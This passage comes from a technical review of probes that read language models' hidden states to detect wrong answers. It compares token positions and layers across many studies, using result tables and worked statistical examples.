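where the pairs combine every right answer, including paraphrases, with every plausible wrong one. This is close to an AUROC for a single question. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if a score from its internal states gives a clearly higher average K than any score from its output probabilities.

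One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine. The candidate answers from Gemma 2 9B included two right ones, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

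The study used about 1,700 questions on four relations that are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label and a book's author. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the instruct version of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B or Gemma 2 9B and had another language model mark them. If the reference answer was missing, they added it.

Gekhman and colleagues also changed the probe's training data. In a model's ordinary replies, right answers come mostly from questions it can answer reliably and wrong answers from questions it can't, so a probe trained on them may learn to detect which kind of question was asked. To avoid this, the researchers took questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, then sampled at a high temperature (which makes the output more random) until it also gave a wrong answer. Each training question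 therefore supplied one right answer and one wrong answer. They did not test whether this improved the probe.

The probe had a higher average K than all three output-based scores for every model and relation. Its average relative advantage over the best of them, which was always P(True), was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations, while the output-based scores had no training.

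For 9% of the questions, none of the 1,000 samples was right, but the probe still ranked the reference answer, which the researchers had added, above every wrong one. A probe that had only learned which answers the model is likely to generate could not do this. However, the right answers in the training data all matched the dataset's wording, as did the reference answers, so the probe could have learned to prefer that wording.

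Better ranking improved accuracy only slightly. Averaged over the three models, greedy decoding was right on 21.2% of the questions, a majority vote on 22.0%, the most probable answer on 22.3% and the probe's choice on 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. To be chosen, a right answer has to score higher than every wrong one, which is much harder than scoring higher than a typical one. If there are 50 different wrong answers and K is 0.9, five wrong answers still rank above the right one. When the researchers added the missing reference answers to the candidates, the probe's accuracy rose to 32.0%.

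### Weaker results from reasoning models

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They sampled ten replies to each of 1,000 questions from each of four datasets and probed the last token before the final answer. They compared the AUROC over all replies with the AUROC within questions that had both right and wrong replies. For comparison, they also scored each answer by its frequency among the ten samples.

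| Dataset | Qwen3-14B: all replies | Qwen3-14B: same question | Qwen3-14B: frequency, same question | Ministral-3-8B: all replies | Ministral-3-8B: same question | Ministral-3-8B: frequency, same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Natural Questions | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
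| SimpleQA | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.53 |

The probe distinguishes right from wrong answers to the same question better than chance, but it scores far below its ordinary result and does only about as well as counting answers. When Xi and colleagues used it to choose a reply, it nearly matched majority voting. They conclude that it mainly detects which questions the model knows. Their result is less favourable than Gekhman and colleagues', but Xi and colleagues applied their probe before the final answer tokens and trained it on ordinary replies. The chain of thought has often named an answer by then, so that position can carry information about the model's choice, but the experiment doesn't show how well a probe on the answer itself would have done.

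Even when a probe can tell right from wrong answers to the same question, the information it uses may also be visible in the text. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, probed the first 48 tokens of reasoning in a small model that runs its layers several times for each token. On a logic task, the probe scored the reply that would end up right above the one that would end up wrong in 74% of 73 pairs. A second language model, trained to make the same prediction from the text alone, did about as well.

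### Probing each option in a multiple-choice question

Multiple-choice questions come with several answers, so researchers don't need to sample them. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, placed a probe on the line break after each option, the post-answer token for that option. They trained it on ARC-Easy, a set of four-option school science questions, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In both models the probe was weak in early layers, improved through the middle layers and remained strong near the final layer.

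They then applied the probe, without retraining it, to a task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for that colour. The probe ranked the options perfectly from layer 12 of 28 in Llama and layer 20 of 36 in Qwen. The right option repeats a word from the question, so a signal that an option matches the question would be enough to produce this ranking.

The labels also limit what the study can show about correctness, because the probe learned to predict the option the model would choose, whether or not it was right. On easy questions the chosen option should mostly be the correct one, but when the model is wrong, a perfect probe would favour the wrong option. The study is good evidence that a model evaluates an option by the time it has read it, but not that the model internally represents the correct answer when it gives a wrong one.

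Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used the true labels instead. They gave the model the question with one option at a time and took the hidden state of the last token. They used 50 labelled questions to calculate the average difference between the right option's hidden state and those of the wrong options, and then chose the option whose hidden state lay furthest in that direction. Compared with choosing the most probable option, this raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, from 35% to 45% for a Llama model, from 41% to 61% for a Qwen model and from 44% to 67% for a Gemma model.

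When the researchers calculated the direction using an empty answer in place of the wrong options, accuracy fell to 26–35%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This new direction mostly indicated that some answer was present. The researchers have since retitled the paper *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, so they may no longer think the hidden states contain much more than the output shows.

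### Before and after a short answer

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, compared probes before and after the answer in Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, GSM8K and MedQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions. The second-last token, which they probed, was probably at or near the end of the answer, because the prompts asked for replies that were short or ended in the answer.

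Their method adds a few trainable vectors to the model's input and trains them together with a linear probe, leaving the model unchanged. The method raised AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.76 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.76 to 0.87 for the largest when the probe was applied after the answer. The method applied before the answer beat an ordinary linear probe applied after the answer in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

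An ordinary probe at the end of the question can therefore miss much of the information the model could extract there. The probes differ, so the comparison doesn't show that the earlier position is as good as the later one. It also pools all questions, so recognising hard questions counts as success. On same-question pairs, the method would still score 0.5 before the answer.

Mrykhin and Malykh also used each model to judge answers written by the others. The largest model was usually the best judge, even of answers it had not written. Part of what a probe detects after an answer may therefore be the model's assessment of the text, whether or not the model wrote it.

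### The shares of the question and the answer

In the full sweep, the base models' probes gained about two thirds as much over guessing at the end of the question as at the last exact answer token. In Xi and colleagues' results, the probe's gain over guessing was between a quarter and a half as large when comparing answers to the same question as it was across all replies. These proportions are rough, because AUROC gains aren't strictly additive and the same-question figures cover only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. Both estimates suggest that most of the ordinary score on short factual answers comes from the question rather than the particular answer.

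A user needs that smaller part to choose between answers, and the best token position for reading it is still uncertain. Orgad and colleagues selected answers using only the last exact answer token, and Xi and colleagues used only the token before the final answer. The advantage that exact answer tokens show in ordinary AUROC may be larger or smaller when comparing answers to the same question.

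## Comparing rules for choosing the token

Anyone who builds a detector needs a rule for choosing the token to probe. Besides taking the last token or averaging over the whole reply, researchers have tried cutting the reply after its first sentence, training a detector to find the tokens that reveal whether the answer is correct, and having a model copy the answer out of the reply.

### Why the last token can lose the signal

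A probe at the last token may miss information about correctness. That token can draw on the whole reply through attention, but training doesn't require the model to gather everything there. Training rewards the model for predicting the next token, which at the end of the Hartford reply is either an end-of-sequence marker or the start of another sentence. The model can predict these without any information about whether Hartford is the right city. Azaria and Mitchell argue that truth helps to predict the following text, but this applies only where that text goes on to discuss the claim.

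The information may also remain in a form that a linear probe can't read. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each either 1 or −1. They have the same sign when the answer is right and opposite signs when it is wrong, and all four combinations are equally common. A non-linear probe could learn this rule, but every weighted sum of the two numbers has an AUROC of 0.5.

The last token can be a worse choice when text follows the answer. In an example from *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was asked which corner of Missouri the radio station WMBH is in. It answered "The Ozark Mountains", repeated this in a full sentence, and was repeating it again when it reached a length limit at the word "of". That word came more than 20 words after the answer, and its hidden state mainly helps predict the next word, which was "southern" the previous time.

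### How averaging dilutes the signal

Averaging over the reply avoids choosing a single token, but it mixes the informative tokens with all the others. To see how much this can weaken the signal in an idealised model, suppose a probe gives each of T tokens an error score, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1. At one token, the mean score is d = 2 higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and at the other tokens there is no difference.

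Averaging shrinks the difference to d/T but shrinks the noise only to 1/√T. The separation between right and wrong answers, in standard deviations, is therefore

(d/T) ÷ (1/√T) = d/√T.

For two normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC = Φ(separation/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two noisy scores. The table gives the results for averaging and for taking the highest error score in the reply.

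| Tokens in the reply | Informative token alone | Average of all tokens | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

Taking the highest token score works better here than averaging, because a single token is enough to raise the maximum. It still works much worse than probing the right token, because random noise is more likely to produce the highest score in a longer reply.

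Real replies differ from this model in ways that can help or hurt averaging. If m tokens carry the signal instead of one, the separation after averaging is m × d/√T. In a reply of 16 tokens, averaging therefore beats the best single token once five or more are informative. But if the noise is the same at every token, averaging doesn't reduce it, and the AUROC at 16 tokens falls to 0.54. The model shows why averaging can fail, but it can't be used to predict the score of an actual probe.

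### Stopping at the first sentence

Models often state the answer early, so *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* probes the hidden state at the end of the reply's first sentence, to get close to the answer without having to identify it. A short program finds the end of that sentence by scanning for the first full stop, ignoring those in decimals, initials and abbreviations such as "Dr." or "U.S.".

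The researchers asked for the briefest possible answers to questions from five datasets, three of which supply a passage to answer from. They set a limit of 30 tokens per answer. For each dataset, they trained a small non-linear probe on 9,000 replies and tested it on between 7,405 and 10,000 others. These are the mean AUROCs over the five datasets:

| Model | End of full reply | End of first sentence | Gain |
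|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.02 |

The largest gain was for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where the AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.89. The researchers chose the layer separately for each position, using a rule based on the geometry of the hidden states. Choosing the layer by the probe's loss on held-out data gave almost the same mean gains for the two instruct models, so the geometric rule is unlikely to explain the improvement.

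The two instruct models differ largely because of how they end their replies. Mistral usually stopped soon after its first sentence, so the two positions were close together. Llama often kept writing until it reached the 30-token limit, as in the reply about WMBH. After the program removed the extra text, the two models had nearly the same AUROC. Much of the last token's weakness in Llama therefore came from how the experiment generated replies, and a prompt or stopping rule that ended them sooner might have removed most of the gap.

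Truncation also helped methods that don't use hidden states. Shortening the samples raised the mean AUROC of semantic entropy, which is based on sampled answers, from 0.53 to 0.75 for Llama but left it at 0.66 for Mistral. The surplus text was evidently a problem in addition to any loss of information at the last token.

To see what changed inside Llama, the paper measures how far apart the hidden states of right and wrong answers are. Fisher separation, which compares the variance between the two classes with the variance within them, rose fourteenfold on TriviaQA, from 0.0013 to 0.0185, but the classes still overlap heavily by this measure. A probe can do well anyway because it needs only the few directions in which the classes differ, while Fisher separation also counts variation unrelated to correctness. The silhouette score, a second measure, compares each hidden state's distance from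 its own class with its distance from the other. It runs from −1 to 1 and rose from 0.006 to 0.101 on TriviaQA. The paper reports that both measures improved on every dataset, but on HotpotQA the silhouette score fell slightly and stayed near zero.

Shortening a reply can change its answer. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama begins with "No", then writes that both are American and concludes "So the answer is yes". The full reply ends with the right answer, but its first sentence gives the wrong one. The paper doesn't say whether the researchers judged the shortened replies again. If they did, some replies had different labels at the two positions, so the results for those positions are not strictly comparable. If they kept the old labels, the probe sometimes had to predict whether a conclusion the model had not yet written would be correct.

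The rule also doesn't help when the whole reply is one long sentence, such as "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...", because the end of the first sentence is then the last generated token. The paper compares the end of the first sentence only with the end of the reply, not with the exact answer tokens, so it is unclear how much of the exact answer's advantage this rule retains.

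### Training a detector to select tokens

Niu, Haddadi and Pang (2025), in *Robust Hallucination Detection in LLMs via Adaptive Token Selection*, choose tokens adaptively rather than at a fixed position. Their method, HaMI, uses multiple-instance learning, in which training labels apply to groups of items rather than single items. Each reply is a group of tokens, so nobody has to label individual tokens. They assume that a wrong reply contains at least a few tokens that reveal the error and that a right reply contains none.

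A small network gives every token an error score. For a reply of T tokens, the method keeps the k highest scores, where k is one tenth of T, rounded down, plus one. The twelve-token Hartford reply would have k = 2. Training takes a wrong and a right reply and minimises

loss = 1 − (mean of the top k scores in the wrong reply) + (mean of the top k scores in the right reply).

Suppose the two highest scores are 0.9 and 0.7 in the wrong reply and 0.3 and 0.1 in the right one. Their averages are 0.8 and 0.2, so the loss is 1 − 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.4. Training lowers the loss by raising the top scores in wrong replies and lowering those in right replies. A word such as "the" occurs in both, so training pushes its score up about as often as down. The loss can fall further only if the network scores tokens using hidden states that differ between right and wrong replies.

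A second term in the loss penalises the squared difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens, so a jump from 0.1 to 0.9 adds 0.64. This term keeps one stray token from dominating, but it also spreads high scores to the tokens next to the answer. Niu and colleagues observe that the selected tokens are associated with the answer but may lie beside it.

They compared the learned selection with three fixed positions, using about 400 test replies per dataset. The AUROCs were:

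| Model and dataset | Mean reply length | First token | Second-last token | Last token | Learned selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 10 tokens | 0.849 | 0.878 | 0.890 | 0.897 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, TriviaQA | 13.5 tokens | 0.844 | 0.849 | 0.873 | 0.903 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, SQuAD | 15 tokens | 0.799 | 0.807 | 0.825 | 0.837 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SQuAD | 17.5 tokens | 0.774 | 0.778 | 0.804 | 0.826 |

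Learned selection was best in all four cases, but on average it beat the last token by only about 0.02 AUROC. With 400 replies split evenly between right and wrong, an AUROC of 0.89 has a standard error of about 0.017. Comparing the rules on the same replies reduces the noise, and seeing a gain in all four cases makes a real improvement more likely, but the gain of 0.007 in the first row could easily be due to chance.

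Niu and colleagues report that their method becomes more effective as replies get longer. From the shortest replies to the longest, the gains over using the last token are 0.007, 0.030, 0.012 and 0.022. The gain is smallest for the shortest replies, but it does not rise steadily with length. Replies of 10 to 17.5 tokens are also weak evidence of what would happen over several paragraphs.

The table's results for learned selection include a second component, which multiplies each hidden state by a factor that increases with the share of sampled answers that agree in meaning. For Llama on TriviaQA, this raised the AUROC of learned selection from 0.854 to 0.897, an increase about six times as large as the gain from choosing tokens instead of taking the last one. Agreement is a single number for the whole reply, so it can help a detector at any token position.

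Without this component, HaMI still scored higher than Azaria and Mitchell's last-token classifier in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The mean gain in AUROC was 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.015 for Mistral Nemo and 0.04 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Most of the gain for Llama 3.3 came from SQuAD, where the AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.77, and a biomedical dataset, where it rose from 0.75 to 0.81. The two classifiers' networks also differ in their number of layers, although changing this number had little effect on HaMI.

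When trained on one dataset and tested on another, the full method beat Azaria and Mitchell's by 7% to 9%. This may be due more to the agreement between samples than to the choice of tokens, because agreement means much the same thing on every dataset.

The assumption behind the method suits short answers better than long ones. If a model correctly names Hartford and then gives the wrong year for its founding, a judge who checks only the answer will mark the reply correct. Training will then lower the score at the false date. An error can also depend on a combination of words. "Water boils at 100 degrees" is true if the next word is "Celsius" and false if it is "Fahrenheit", so the hidden state at "100" can't show whether the completed claim is true.

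### Statements that end with the claim

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that most last-token probes assume a signal from earlier in the statement reaches the last token intact. In "Boston is in the US.", the full stop would have to carry all the information about whether the statement is true. They recommend probing where the words complete the claim, and say a method should find this position automatically because users don't know it in advance.

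These experiments use ready-made statements rather than a model's own answers. The statement "The city of Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false only at the word "Latvia". The three datasets contain 7,252 statements about cities, 6,903 about medicines and 8,500 about word meanings. Some statements are true, some are false, and some are about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The correct label for this last group is "neither", because a model can't have learned anything about those things.

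The method, sAwMIL, trains in three stages. First, a linear classifier learns from whole statements, as in multiple-instance learning, and scores every token. Second, tokens that score above a chosen threshold and belong to the part that completes the claim get a positive label, and all other tokens get a negative label. Third, an ordinary linear classifier trains on these token labels. Repeating these stages for "true", "false" and "neither" produces three classifiers, which are then combined. Unlike HaMI, sAwMIL therefore requires information about where the claim ends, but only for training.

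Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, sAwMIL beat a comparable classifier trained on the last token in 46 of 48 combinations of model and dataset. The two methods performed about equally well in the other two, which both involved word definitions. These results are weaker evidence against the last token than they look, because the comparison appears to have applied both classifiers to every token and used the highest scores. The last-token classifier had never been trained to give low scores to words such as "city" and "of".

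When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested the last-token classifier on last tokens, it performed about as well as sAwMIL. That makes sense for these statements, because only a full stop follows "Latvia". The better arguments for sAwMIL are that it also works when a user doesn't know where the claim ends and that it transferred better to new datasets.

A last-token probe can give the wrong result when more text follows the statement. In one of their examples, they applied a simpler last-token probe, trained to separate true from false statements, to a false statement inside a longer prompt. The probe's score was 0.39 at the statement's full stop, correctly indicating "false", but 0.95 at the question mark that ended the prompt, indicating "true". This mistake doesn't prove that the signal had disappeared by then, because the probe had been trained on plain statements, and one trained on prompts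 of this kind might still have found it.

### Single tokens and sliding windows

*What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares five rules. One uses only the first token, another uses only the last, and a third combines the features of all tokens into one input. The per-token rule classifies each token separately and flags the reply if any token looks wrong. The fifth rule does the same with overlapping groups of neighbouring tokens, called windows. For example, windows of four tokens with a step of two cover tokens 1 to 4, 3 to 6, and so on.

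The researchers tested two models with 7 billion parameters on news summaries from CNN/Daily Mail and on HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting false or unsupported content. The figures are accuracies:

| Rule | Llama 2: summaries | Llama 2: HaluEval | Vicuna: summaries | Vicuna: HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens combined | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| First token | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
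| Last token | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Each token separately | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Windows of two, step one | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Windows of four, step two | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Windows of eight, step four | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

These figures suggest that token position has a very large effect, but the last-token results are hard to reconcile with other studies, in which last-token probes usually do clearly better than chance. The same paper reports an accuracy of 0.76 on HaluEval for Llama 2 when the detector used only hidden states, so the task doesn't explain the discrepancy. In the comparison of token rules, the detector used all the extracted features together, including attention patterns and output probabilities, and the hidden states came only from the last layer. A badly placed cut-off could also bring accuracy close to 0.5 even if the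 scores ranked the replies fairly well, and the comparison doesn't report AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off.

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results for the first and last tokens to a lack of context. That is plausible for the first token, but the last token's hidden state can contain information from the entire reply, and combining all tokens includes all of it. They suggest that noisy labels hurt the per-token rule's results, which would make sense if many tokens in a wrong reply are not themselves wrong.

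The high accuracy of windows is also surprising, because a single false alarm is enough to misclassify a sound reply. With 30 independent windows and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, the rule would flag 79% of sound replies. To classify 85% of them correctly, it would need a rate of about 0.5% per window. Real windows overlap, which loosens this requirement, but the detector must still be far more reliable on each window than it was on the last token. The results support the idea that errors are easier to detect from a few neighbouring tokens than from one, but they are weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

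### When the position matters

The amount and kind of text after the answer explain much of the disagreement between these studies. When Mistral stopped soon after its answer in the truncation experiment, moving the probe raised mean AUROC by about 0.02. The average gain was similar in HaMI's comparison, where replies averaged at most 17.5 tokens. When Llama kept writing up to the limit, the gain was 0.15. A study whose texts all end at the claim can therefore find the last token good enough without contradicting a study of longer replies.

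But length alone is not a reliable guide. In Orgad and colleagues' results for the base Mistral model, a single extra token probably caused the drop on film reviews, yet the end of the reply did slightly better than the exact answer on questions about film characters. A final token can still encode correctness if predicting what comes next depends on the answer, or if the model has gathered the relevant information there.

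It is equally hard to say in general which of the last two tokens is better. Orgad and colleagues found that the second-last token was better on average for the base Mistral model, while Niu and colleagues found that the last token was better in all four cases they compared. The last token can be a full stop in one experiment and part of a name in another, so a result for one prompt format may not hold for a different one.

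### Finding the answer without knowing whether it is right

*Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* considers using the exact answer tokens impractical because locating them requires either the correct answer or a second language model. Niu and colleagues add that the detector then depends on how well that model extracts the answer.

The first part of this objection is mistaken because finding an answer doesn't require checking it. A reader can pick out "New Haven" as the answer in a sentence about Connecticut's capital without knowing that it is wrong. Labelling the training replies requires reference answers, as it does for any correctness probe, but the trained probe needs only the position of the answer.

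Extracting the answer may also not require a second model, since models in Orgad and colleagues' trial failed to extract it from only 1% to 5% of their own replies. However, the main experiments relied partly on reference answers, so they don't measure how well the detector would work if a model extracted every answer.

Extraction errors would lower the score, but probably not by enough to cancel the benefit. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 when the answer is located correctly, but extraction fails on 5% of both right and wrong replies, giving them meaningless scores. Extraction then succeeds for both replies in about 90% (0.95 × 0.95) of the pairs of a right and a wrong reply, and the overall AUROC is 0.9025 × 0.85 + 0.0975 × 0.5, or about 0.82. With a failure rate of 1%, it is 0.84. The loss of about 0.03 at a 5% failure rate would leave most of the 0.14 advantage over the last token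 that Mistral's instruct model showed on TriviaQA, but it would exceed the 0.02 advantage that Llama's showed.

Extracting the answer adds a modest amount of computation for short replies, because the model has to process the question and the reply again and write a few words. Scanning for the end of a sentence takes almost no computation, and the basic version of HaMI only has to run a small network on each token. The version of HaMI with the best results needs several sampled answers and a way to judge whether they agree, so it probably takes more computation than a single extraction.

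For replies without a clear answer, a detector would need a fallback token, such as the last one. A probe trained on answer tokens may give misleading scores on that token, so the fallback needs its own probe. A developer would also have to put the two probes' scores on a common scale, or a reply could rank higher because the detector failed to extract an answer from it.

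## Comparing layers across models and tasks

Anyone who trains a probe has to choose a layer as well as a token. Researchers justify their choice of layer with three claims that are easy to confuse: the last layer is not the best one to probe, the middle layer is the best one, and the same layer is best in every case. Published tests mostly support the first claim, although the last layer is often only slightly worse than the best one. The best layer is close to the middle of the model in some tests and about 70% of the way through in others. It changes with the model, the task and the detector.

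### Best layers in published tests

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell compared five of the 32 layers in two models and got their best results from intermediate layers. Orgad and colleagues mapped many more positions but say only that "middle to later layers" often work best. According to *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, they tested every fifth layer from 1 to 31, so they could have missed a narrow peak between two tested layers.

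Niu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of questions. The AUROC of their token-selecting detector rose through the early layers, peaked between layers 12 and 16, then fell to a fairly stable level. When they added the agreement between sampled answers, the curve flattened, and the early layers gained most. This makes sense because agreement helps most where the hidden states contain little other useful information.

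Newer studies cover other model families. *DRIFT* (2026) trained a separate detector on each layer of Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on WebQuestions, a set of factual questions. AUROC peaked at 0.877 around layer 20 of 28 and then declined gradually. *HD-NDEs* (2025) compared four intermediate layers of Vicuna-13B with the last one, using statements about companies. Detection worked better overall from layers 20 and 24 than from the last layer, while the results for layers 16 and 28 depended on the detection method.

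In *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, Liang and Wang (2025) searched for the layer of Llama 3.1 8B to use for detecting invented names, dates and citations, and selected layer 22. In *DECK*, Chauhan (2026) tested four layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct on trivia questions, and the last one scored highest.

| Study | Model | Layers in model | Token read | Best layer |
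|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azaria and Mitchell | OPT-6.7b, Llama 2 7B | 32 | Last token of a statement | Intermediate, from a choice of 16, 20, 24, 28 and 32 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B | 32 | Many positions | Usually middle to later |
| Niu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Chosen by the detector | 12–16 |
| *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* | Four Llama models, one Mistral model | 16–32 | Last generated token | Intermediate, varying with the dataset |
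| *DRIFT* | Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | Answer tokens | About 20 |
| *HD-NDEs* | Vicuna-13B | 40 | Sequence of tokens | 20 and 24, from a choice of five |
| Liang and Wang | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | Each token separately | 22 |
| Chauhan | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 32 | Last generated token | 32, from a choice of 8, 16, 24 and 32 |

The two precise results for Llama 3.1 8B differ. Niu and colleagues' is near the middle of the model, while Liang and Wang's is layer 22 of 32, more than two thirds of the way through. Niu and colleagues judged whole answers to short questions, and Liang and Wang classified single tokens in long texts, so different layers may suit the two tasks. Liang and Wang also searched at most eight layers, starting from three random ones and trying five more. They weighed detection against an estimate of how much the probe disturbs the language model, so layer 22 may not be the best layer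 for detection alone.

For Qwen2.5-7B, the same search gave "layer 29", although the model has only 28 layers. The number may be a mistake, or the count may include the input embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) as layer 1, which would make layer 29 the last layer. By default, before any search, Liang and Wang place the probe 95% of the way through the model, at layer 30 of 32, based on earlier reports that medium-to-high layers contain rich semantic structure. This default shows that researchers still choose very late layers, but it isn't evidence that such layers are best.

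No layer number is best for every model. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the best single layer was 14 for a Llama model, 16 for a Mistral model and 18 for a Qwen model. The relative depth of the best layer also varies, even within one model family. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a mathematical problem has a solution, which is a different target from the correctness of an answer. The best layer was 18 of 36 for Qwen3-4B (half the depth) and 36 of 48 for Qwen3-30B (three quarters of the depth).

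### A fair test of the last layer

Comparing the best intermediate layer with the last layer is biased if both scores come from the same test data. If all 32 layers were equally good and only chance separated their scores, an intermediate layer would still score highest about 94% of the time, because 30 of the 32 layers are intermediate.

Its score will also be too high. If every layer has a true AUROC of 0.80 and the estimates have a standard error σ, the expected highest score is roughly

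0.80 + 2.07 × σ × √(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the errors of different layers and 2.07 is the expected maximum of 32 independent standard normal values. With σ = 0.02 and independent errors, the best layer appears to score 0.84. Real errors are strongly correlated, because every layer processes the same questions and neighbouring layers have similar hidden states. With ρ = 0.9, the apparent score is about 0.81.

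Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer on one set of answers and measuring its AUROC on another, as Orgad and colleagues and Niu and colleagues did. Large test sets also reduce it. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) measured the effect for directions that represent concepts such as truthfulness. The researchers chose the best layer on one held-out set and tested on another. Their preset layer was within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer for every model and concept. For truthfulness in a Qwen model, the preset layer scored 0.961 and the best layer scored 0.967. Layers have little room to differ when scores are this high, so harder tasks could show larger gaps.

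Chauhan's result is the clearest exception to the usual pattern. The probes used the last token of the reply, with 500 TriviaQA answers split evenly between training and testing. A second test applied probes trained on TriviaQA to SelfAware, a set of questions that nobody can answer. These were the AUROCs:

| Layer of 32 | TriviaQA | Trained on TriviaQA, tested on SelfAware |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
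| 16 | 0.71 | 0.47 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| 32 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

The TriviaQA scores have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.06, so they don't show that the last layer is best. A modest peak at an earlier layer is still possible, especially since Chauhan skipped layers 9 to 15, which include most of the region where Niu and colleagues found theirs. But the experiment makes it unlikely that the last layer of this model had lost most of the correctness signal.

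The last layer, which had been the best, was the worst on SelfAware. A layer that works well on one dataset may therefore be a poor choice for another. But the evidence is weak, because only 36 of the 500 SelfAware responses were correct, and only layer 8 remained distinguishable from guessing after a correction for testing four layers. The task was also different, since the probes had learned to recognise correct trivia answers, while a correct response to an unanswerable question is presumably one that declines to answer.

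In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) also found that probes did worse at the exact middle layer than at the last layer. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, probes had AUROCs of 0.638 at layer 16, 0.668 at layer 24 and 0.661 at layer 32. The test set had about 120 questions (15% of 817), so the difference between layers 24 and 32 is negligible.

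The shape of the curve also depends on the detector. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) uses a measure of statistical dependence between hidden states, which needs no trained probe. It tested all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B and all 42 of Gemma 2 9B, and found nearly flat curves that rise slightly around the middle layers. These curves are consistent with the peaks that trained probes find, since a probe can use a direction in the hidden state that a general measure of dependence doesn't capture.

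### Why late layers may be worse

A common explanation is that the last layers specialise in predicting the next token, which often doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. Earlier layers don't produce that prediction directly, so they may represent the claim in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

Work on other tasks makes it plausible that intermediate layers encode answer correctness. *Layer by Layer* (Skean et al., 2025) shows that intermediate layers can encode rich information across a range of architectures and domains. *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, which draws partly on that paper, suggests that these layers balance preserving the input with abstracting from it. *PARALLAX* (2026) asserts that next-token prediction dominates the final layers.

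The idea that predicting the next token crowds out the correctness signal is still a hypothesis. Each layer adds its output to the running hidden state, so earlier information may remain but make up a smaller part of the total, or become harder for a linear probe to separate from the rest. Later layers can also gain information from other tokens through attention.

Two results from *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* fit the hypothesis that late layers prepare the output, but don't prove it. In Qwen3-1.7B, a probe for correctness was most accurate in the middle of the network, while a probe that separated refusals from wrong answers kept improving up to the deepest layer. The hypothesis would explain this difference because refusing changes the next words and being wrong usually doesn't. On obscure questions, though, the correctness probe's accuracy varied so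 little across layers that those within one standard error of the best spanned nearly the whole network.

In image classification, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* trained classifiers on each layer of a vision model, and accuracy rose steadily up to the final layer. The model was originally trained to classify images, so its last layers already suited the new task. The usefulness of late layers probably depends on how closely the probe's target matches the output the model learned to produce.

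### Four hypotheses about intermediate layers

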